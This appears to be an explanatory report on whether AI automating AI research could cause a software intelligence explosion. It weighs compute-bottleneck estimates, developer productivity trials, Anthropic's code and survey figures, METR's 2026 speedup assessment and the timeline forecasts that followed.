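AI systems that could do every task in AI research would still have to test their ideas. Researchers can rarely predict how a change to a model's design or training will turn out, so they train models with and without the change and compare them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, while the final training runs of released models used 10%.

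A software intelligence explosion would add researchers without adding hardware. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 processors for experiments, or 100 processors per researcher. If it adds a million AI researchers and no processors, each researcher gets about a tenth of a processor, which is equivalent to one processor for about two and a half hours a day. The real share would be smaller, because the AI researchers also need processors to run on.

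With so little computing power each, most of them could run only small experiments. Training a tiny model shows whether the code works and whether a change helps at that size. Training several small models of increasing size shows whether the benefit grows or shrinks. But only a near-frontier test, on a model almost as large as the company's best, shows directly whether the benefit holds at that size. Whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones is a key question for a software intelligence explosion, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI.

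### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. More labour could help a laboratory choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. But if every good idea eventually needs an expensive test, extra labour will soon stop helping. Their model adds computing power to the growth equation described earlier:

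dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × F^λ

F = [γ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

A, β and λ mean the same as before, and θ (theta) is a constant. F is total research effort, which combines computing power for experiments (C) with research labour (L). γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour.

If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power without limit, and full automation leads to an explosion whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many researchers the laboratory runs. An explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. With a negative β, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

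Even if computing power stays fixed, the ceiling on research effort can still be high. If labour becomes unlimited, research effort rises by a factor of (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, the formula gives 32 for that case, but only 2 if σ is 0.5.

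To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily replace labour with computing power should shift its spending towards computing power. In their model, each 1% rise in the relative price of labour raises computing power per employee by σ%. The first version of the model gave a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power looked like good substitutes.

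Their second version replaces C with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

N = x × C/T

T is the computing power that the company uses to train its frontier models, and x accounts for what it can learn from smaller runs. If experiments a thousandth of the full size are informative enough, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

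An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. That implies a σ of 2. But suppose frontier training runs have also grown a hundredfold. Each near-frontier experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet the company runs exactly as many per researcher as before. Because the price change hasn't affected the number of experiments per researcher, this implies a σ of 0.

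Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They consider the data for the first somewhat better, but point out that if it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't have changed the estimate. Their lack of direct figures for experiments weakens that argument. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments use nine times as much computing power as final training runs. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the second estimate if it stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could make that estimate badly wrong.

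The fixed ratio also means the second calculation contains no independent information about experiments. In effect, it tests whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when labour was relatively expensive. Apparently they didn't, but they could have had many reasons to keep hiring.

The first estimate, 2.58, is also less secure than it appears. Whitfill and Wu repeated their calculations with different years, companies and prices, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. But one way of calculating the price of computing power lowered the first estimate to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. With equal weights, that value would cap the speedup at about 300 times. This would be enough to establish the capability claim, though it isn't an explosion in the mathematical sense.

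### Cheaper experiments and better predictions

Better software probably won't relieve the shortage for experiments near the frontier. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a given model, a laboratory can repeat last year's experiments with half the computing power. But the laboratory will probably use the same method to train a better model on all its processors, and testing an idea near the new frontier will then take as much computing power as before. In the formula for N, efficiency gains increase what can be done with C and with T by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change.

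If a laboratory halved the size of its biggest training run, it could do twice as many near-frontier experiments with the same processors, but the resulting model would be less capable. This might be worthwhile if the extra experiments led to a much better model later, though a company with competitors would find it hard to wait.

Improving x is a more promising way to ease the limit on computing power. Whitfill and Wu assume that x stays fixed, so AI systems are no better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If AI researchers learned to get the same information from runs a tenth of the size, the laboratory could do ten times as many useful experiments on the same hardware. Chan and colleagues write that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and that more research could plausibly improve their methods. They also suggest shifting towards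 ideas that need less computing power or no experiments at all.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Past progress gives some idea of how much small experiments can achieve. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which improvements were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much computing power each one saved. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for untested improvements still gave less than a hundredfold gain.

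Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach one level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. When they extended these trends to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, the total gain from all the improvements was 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale, accounted for 88% of the doublings in that total.

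Much of the apparent progress in ideas may therefore have come from using a few ideas with more computing power. If computing power stopped growing, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too. Historical estimates would then overstate r in a software intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. A laboratory with today's hardware could still benefit from a new idea that works better at larger scales, up to the scale its hardware allows, but it would first have to recognize the idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might make small models worse and large models better.

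The second change shows how a prediction from small models can fail. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend additional computing power mainly on larger models, with a smaller increase in data. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase both equally. Later studies traced part of the error to the small size of the models Kaplan's group had used. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction increased efficiency 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice. Chan and colleagues cite both the OpenAI and DeepMind studies as examples of extrapolation from small scales, but only the DeepMind study gave good advice about large models.

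Yet Gundlach and colleagues' own result extrapolates from models with at most 29 million *parameters*, the numbers a model adjusts in training. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger. If the extrapolation is sound, researchers could have seen the Transformer's growing advantage by comparing a series of tiny models, which supports the hope that x can be large. If not, the 88% figure is in doubt. They found that the two changes still accounted for most of the gains when they varied the gap between the trends by 25%, but that doesn't test whether the trends continue to the scale of frontier models.

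Their study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that scale-dependent improvements could create a bottleneck in computing power, which would make an explosion less likely. But it adds that some earlier analyses underestimated the overall pace of software progress, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely.

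Gundlach and colleagues also found that the improvements they tested produced a 7.9-fold gain in total, far less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. If thousands of automated researchers each found a small improvement in isolation, the combined benefit could also be smaller than the separate gains suggest. The laboratory would have to use more computing power to find out which improvements work together.

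### The time between one model and the next

More processors don't remove every delay, because training consists partly of calculations that have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell points out that extra processors let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each sequence of calculations requires better technology, such as faster chips. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much their length would slow an intelligence explosion.

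Experiments also have to run one after another when the result of one determines what to try next. Suppose a project needs ten such experiments, each lasting two weeks, and people take a week after each to analyse the result and plan the next one. The project takes 30 weeks. If AI researchers do the analysis and planning instantly, it still takes 20 weeks, so progress is only 1.5 times as fast. More AI researchers could start more projects like this one, but they couldn't finish any of them sooner without changing the experiments.

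A laboratory also could not avoid running experiments in sequence by trying everything at once. Trammell imagines a model with ten trillion parameters, each with only two possible values. It would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many even to store. Researchers therefore have to use early results to decide what to try next.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than human researchers. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. After that, the laboratory would still need better ways to divide the work as it added more AI researchers.

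The length of training runs is a problem for fast timetables. In the 17-month calculation described earlier, the third doubling of software quality takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. A laboratory couldn't complete a three-month training run for each of those later doublings. It would have to achieve several doublings in each run, or improve its AI systems without training a new one from scratch.

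Ord works out what such a delay does to growth in general. He describes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, because

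2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

If the rounds shortened more slowly, lasting 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and infinitely many rounds could not fit into a finite period. Ord proves that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite number and the improvements add up to an infinite one, so bigger improvements in each round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

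A minimum time for each round therefore rules out infinite growth but still allows very fast growth. Suppose every round takes three months. If each round doubles software quality, the software becomes 16 times better in a year. If the four rounds instead improve it by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, it becomes 1,024 times better, and growth accelerates even though the rounds never get shorter. So the length of a training run matters less for the capability claim than whether each model can improve on the last by a larger factor.

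The usual reply to the delay is that a laboratory can keep improving one model through post-training. The agents in PostTrainBench post-trained a small model in under ten hours, so rounds of post-training on a frontier model could plausibly take much less than three months. Chan and colleagues add that more efficient training lets a laboratory reach a given level of capability sooner. They don't know how far either approach can go. Post-training may eventually stop improving a particular model, and a laboratory may prefer to use efficiency gains to train a more capable model rather than to shorten the run.

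### Where the training data comes from

Extra researchers and processors are also of limited use if a model has nothing new to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. People can write demonstrations for models to imitate, but may struggle to do so once the models surpass them.

In mathematics, coding and parts of AI research, models can get around the shortage of data by learning from their own attempts that pass an automatic check. In AI research, the check takes little computing power when the model being tested is small. When an idea has to be tested near the frontier, each piece of feedback takes a large amount of computing power, so a shortage of processors limits how much data models can get this way.

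Data may matter more than most models of the feedback loop assume. Epoch AI suggests that better data could account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar argument. They say that removing poor material from existing text looks like a one-time gain, but that post-training data should be easier to expand, because AI systems can help design new practice problems and the programs that check them.

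That doesn't work where the answer can only come from the outside world, as in experiments on cells, animals or patients. Ord adds that existing data lacks much of the knowledge that is hard to put into words or depends on context. In these areas, even a laboratory with excellent automated researchers would have to wait for hospitals, firms and other institutions, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The limit is much weaker for mathematics, coding and AI research, so it restricts how many fields could speed up more than whether an acceleration could start.

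### Evidence that would decide between the two estimates

Chan and colleagues say more data is needed to settle whether computing power would be a bottleneck, and Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a laboratory could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they propose using AI labour instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

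Another advantage of AI labour is that a laboratory can increase it by a large factor. The table applies Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort to a team that gets more labour but no more computing power, assuming the two start with equal weight.

| Increase in labour | Research effort if σ is 0 | Research effort if σ is 0.83 | Research effort if σ is 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
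| 10 times | 1 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1 | 6.0 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 32 | Unlimited |

Doubling the labour would show whether σ is near 0, but it would hardly distinguish a σ of 0.83 from one of 2.58. That would take something closer to a hundredfold increase. Managers' guesses about doubling their teams are therefore unlikely to settle whether σ is above 1.

The experiment would also have to cover models of different sizes, because Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ over what happens as frontier models grow. Suppose frontier training runs become ten times larger. If researchers can still find improvements with experiments of the same size, x has risen tenfold, and the first version, which counts raw computing power, is correct. If the smallest useful experiment has also become ten times larger, x hasn't changed, and the second version, which counts near-frontier experiments, is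 correct.

Laboratories could estimate x from their own records. For each change they adopted, they could find the smallest experiment that correctly predicted its benefit in the full-sized model, then check whether those experiments have grown along with frontier models. They would also have to include promising changes that failed at full size, since successes alone would make small experiments look too reliable. Publishing these figures, along with yearly totals for experiments and for final training runs, would replace the fixed one-third ratio on which both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates depend.

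## What measured speedups show, and what self-reports show

By the autumn of 2026, engineers at Anthropic were merging eight times as much code as before, research staff thought AI let them produce about four times as much, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. These figures for how much AI was speeding up work can all be true because they measure different things.

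*Output* is how much work staff produce, measured, for example, in lines of code. A *task speedup* is how much faster a task goes with AI. The *research-labour speedup* is how many times faster researchers would have to do all their work, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. The *progress speedup* is how much faster models improve than they did in a stated earlier period. The capability claim depends on the progress speedup.

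Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and AI lets them write eight times as many lines in the same hours. If AI uses twice as many lines as people for the same job, the researchers get four times as much coding done, a task speedup of 4. Their other work goes no faster. If coding and other work matter equally and can partly replace each other, research labour speeds up by √4, or 2. Research also needs computing power, which stays the same. If labour and computing power matter equally, software improves √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. But models also improve because companies use more and more computing power to train them. If half of past progress came from that growth, and the growth continues at its old pace, overall progress is (1 + 1.4) ÷ 2, or 1.2, times as fast as before.

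Under these assumptions, an eightfold rise in output translates to a 20% rise in the pace of progress. Other assumptions would give a different figure, so anyone who uses code counts or staff surveys as evidence of faster progress has to defend each step of the inference.

### Trials with software developers

The best-known experiment on task speedups is a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the participants as experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

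The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. It came from early-2025 tools and from developers who knew their projects so well that they needed less help. Their mistake about their own speed matters more, because AI companies still ask their staff how much AI helps them.

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, in which 10 developers from the original study and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no effect.

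METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

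Leaving out a few tasks can hide a large speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial measures no speedup. METR thinks such choices affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing people and tasks are probably the ones for which AI helped most.

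Developers who ran agents also found it hard to say how long each task took, because they often worked on something else while they waited. Some said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in how much testing or documentation they added, so the times weren't always comparable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. METR could instead assign each developer to work always with AI or always without it. Developers then couldn't withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

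Benchmarks don't have this recruitment problem, but they can make agents look more useful than they are. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill and colleagues studied code that recent agents had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software-repair benchmark described earlier. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% would produce acceptable code about 40% of the time. Human feedback could make some of the rejected code acceptable, but benchmark scores don't include the time that takes.

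### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic asked them to consider only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded work they took on just because AI made it easy. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but finds the overall claim plausible.

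According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, if the 4x answer were literally true, Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which nobody had AI but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The article describes a speedup that large as very unlikely.

Anthropic's own statements also fit poorly with a literal reading of its staff's estimate of a fourfold speedup. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that, if computing power stays the same, research speed could rise roughly as labour to the power 0.55. By that formula, a fourfold speedup in research labour would make research about 2.1 times as fast. But in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress. Either the staff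 overestimated their speedup, or extra labour helps research less than Greenblatt's formula implies.

In the 2025 trial, developers who thought they were 20% faster were about 16% slower in work done per hour, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, a reported speedup of four would mean a true speedup of about 2.8. Nobody knows whether they make this error, since they have far more practice with AI and far better models than the developers in the trial had.

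Surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low, and cited an internal survey. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey was little evidence about the overall risk. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

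METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had seen only the report.

### How much research is in eight times as much code

Anthropic's count of merged code doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, and reached eight times their earlier level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says the count almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity, not quality.

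Some of the new code does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would have assigned an engineer to make them if it had considered them worth four years of work. Counting them as four years of saved labour would overstate their value.

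Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for research labour. He gives the result as his own opinion, with which some of his colleagues disagree. Kwa (2026) begins with a simple formula:

U = M^β

M is the rise in code output, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the research-labour speedup. If M is 8 and β is 1/2, U is √8, or about 2.8.

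The formula assumes that code and other work are moderately good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Kwa then lets σ vary. If g is how much faster researchers write code in each hour they spend on it, the general formulas are

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Since M is known, each value of σ implies values for g, U, and the share of time researchers now spend coding.

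| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Time now spent coding | Research-labour speedup (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The overall speedup hardly changes from row to row. If extra code is of little use without extra ideas, researchers would move time from coding to other work, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. That would have freed many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller coding speedup would explain the same output.

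This stability is partly a coincidence. Kwa shows that the first correction for σ is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. If M were 20, meaning twenty times as much code, the answer would depend far more on σ.

Kwa's model also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. If σ were 0 and coding had originally taken half their time, sensible researchers would at most double their code, because any more would be useless. Kwa therefore concludes from the eightfold rise that σ can't be 0. But researchers might write useless code because it is easy, fun or convenient, or because company policy encourages it. The amount of code would then be much weaker evidence about σ, and the research-labour speedup could be below 2. Kwa lists this among the main ways he could be wrong, and the 2025 trial makes it a serious possibility, since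 developers who misjudge how much AI helps them may also misjudge when to use it.

AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allows for this, U falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. If the factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and U falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

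Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about half of the eightfold rise. At the end of 2025, AI already wrote most of the code, and code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then more than tripled over the next two quarters. For wordiness to explain that later rise, AI would have had to become much wordier in six months. That is possible if researchers have stopped reading the code closely, but Kwa has seen little sign of added wordiness in the newer models.

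He also gives reasons why U could be higher. The model assumes that AI helps only with code, and a speedup of 1.3 on everything else would raise U from 2.83 to 3.22. His best guess for coding agents alone is about 2.5. Under Greenblatt's formula, a U of 2.83 would make research about 1.8 times as fast, and the lower range of 1.84 to 2.08 would make it about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. U would have to reach about 3.5 for research to be twice as fast.

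### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment instead measured how fast the models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

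The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such indexes use *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In its usual form, the expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model doesn't have to take every test, so old and new models can share one scale even if they have few benchmarks in common. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method Anthropic described for Mythos Preview, puts the data at about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

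Anthropic looks for an acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores over time and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. METR estimates this ratio at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), comparing the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. At that ratio, an index that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19.

Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A company catching up with its rivals could also speed up relative to its own trend while the frontier sped up less. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised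 by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

Outsiders also can't reproduce METR's figure of 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic had published a figure of about 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer internal models. He adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The internal models are evidence against that view, but only Anthropic and people it gives access to can test them.

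The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is even less certain. METR guesses about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. The 80% therefore refers to why progress is still fast now, not to the initial speedup.

A new training method could have produced the acceleration METR found. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That earlier acceleration was as large as the one METR found, and it came before coding agents could do much research. METR attributed most of the later acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

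METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warns that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought a doubling was likely.

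Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Claude, mainly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Readers have to trust METR's judgment to an unusual degree, though none of this shows that the estimate is wrong.

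METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. This conflicts with the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, which implies that a shortage of near-frontier experiments should already be holding research back. But Globaia reports that METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and that METR may have missed some. The details are redacted, so the public can't compare them with Whitfill and Wu's data.

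### Just below two, or just above

The difference between slightly less and slightly more than a doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. The company reaches the threshold if progress is twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

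The private version of that report was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Given that uncertainty, "about two" would have been a more informative answer than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thinks these models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Both judgments can be true because a laboratory can speed up its research a great deal before its models can cause a catastrophe.

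### Working back from progress to labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

A model's *effective compute* is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Suppose each of these used to double once a year, so effective compute doubled twice a year. To grow twice as fast, effective compute has to double four times a year. If training compute still doubles once, software efficiency has to double three times, which is three times its old rate. Cotra puts the necessary software speedup at about 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

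If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, speeding up software progress by a factor of 2 to 3 requires speeding up research labour by the square of that, or 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. She compares a tenfold speedup to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

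Cotra's figure of 10 is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff have reported informally. The agreement gives both figures some support, but each is weak evidence on its own. Kwa's best guess for the second quarter of 2026 is much lower, at 2.5. If half of past progress came from training compute, as in the example above, a research-labour speedup of 2.5 would give a progress speedup of only (1 + √2.5) ÷ 2, or about 1.3, which is at the low end of what METR would find unsurprising.

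The gap could exist partly because Anthropic gained better models between spring and autumn, and partly because Kwa counted only help with code. Otherwise, either factors other than AI account for more of the acceleration than METR thinks, or labour matters more to progress than Cotra assumes. Data on how Anthropic's staff now spend their time would help to decide. In Kwa's model, they would spend 17% of their time on coding if σ is 0.5, and 83% if σ is 2.

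### From a speedup to a forecast

The AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to revise its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This fits METR's numbers, since 80% of a 90% increase is a 72% increase. The 1.7 figure puts the real world about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

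They forecast when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive, meaning roughly AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could have the best human team in the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, previously gave even odds of this happening before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

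| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in staff's self-reported labour speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speedup from each index point | July or December 2027 |
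| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |

The methods give similar dates, but they aren't independent, because most of them use data from Anthropic. An error in what Anthropic measures or reports could shift several of the dates in the same direction.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that match METR's figure therefore means discarding more than 96% of them and trusting the rest. That is the right procedure if the model was sound and an unlikely outcome occurred. But if the forecast missed because part of the model is wrong, the remaining runs contain the same fault. Lifland and colleagues look for such faults, but describe their analysis as highly preliminary. When they also require a speedup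 of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moves later, because fewer of the remaining runs show explosive growth.

Forecasts based on self-reported speedups can tolerate a consistent exaggeration. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described a method that extrapolates the gain, meaning the speedup minus one. If the gain doubles every six months, a reported speedup of 3 becomes 5 after six months and 9 after a year. If staff always report twice the true gain, the true speedup today is 2, and it reaches 5 after a year instead of six months. The exaggeration therefore makes the forecast too early by only one doubling time. The forecast would go badly wrong only if the exaggeration changed over time, for instance because staff grew more enthusiastic as the models improved.

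### Well-specified work and the rest

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how performance on them relates to broader real-world capability. AECI consists of benchmarks, which need gradable questions. Developers can train models on similar questions, so a laboratory with faster engineering may improve at answering them first.

An average speedup can hide differences between kinds of ability. Suppose a company's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before at gradable tasks but no faster at judgment. The index would show 1.9, and an index that weighted the two equally would show 1.45, but a customer who needed judgment would notice no acceleration.

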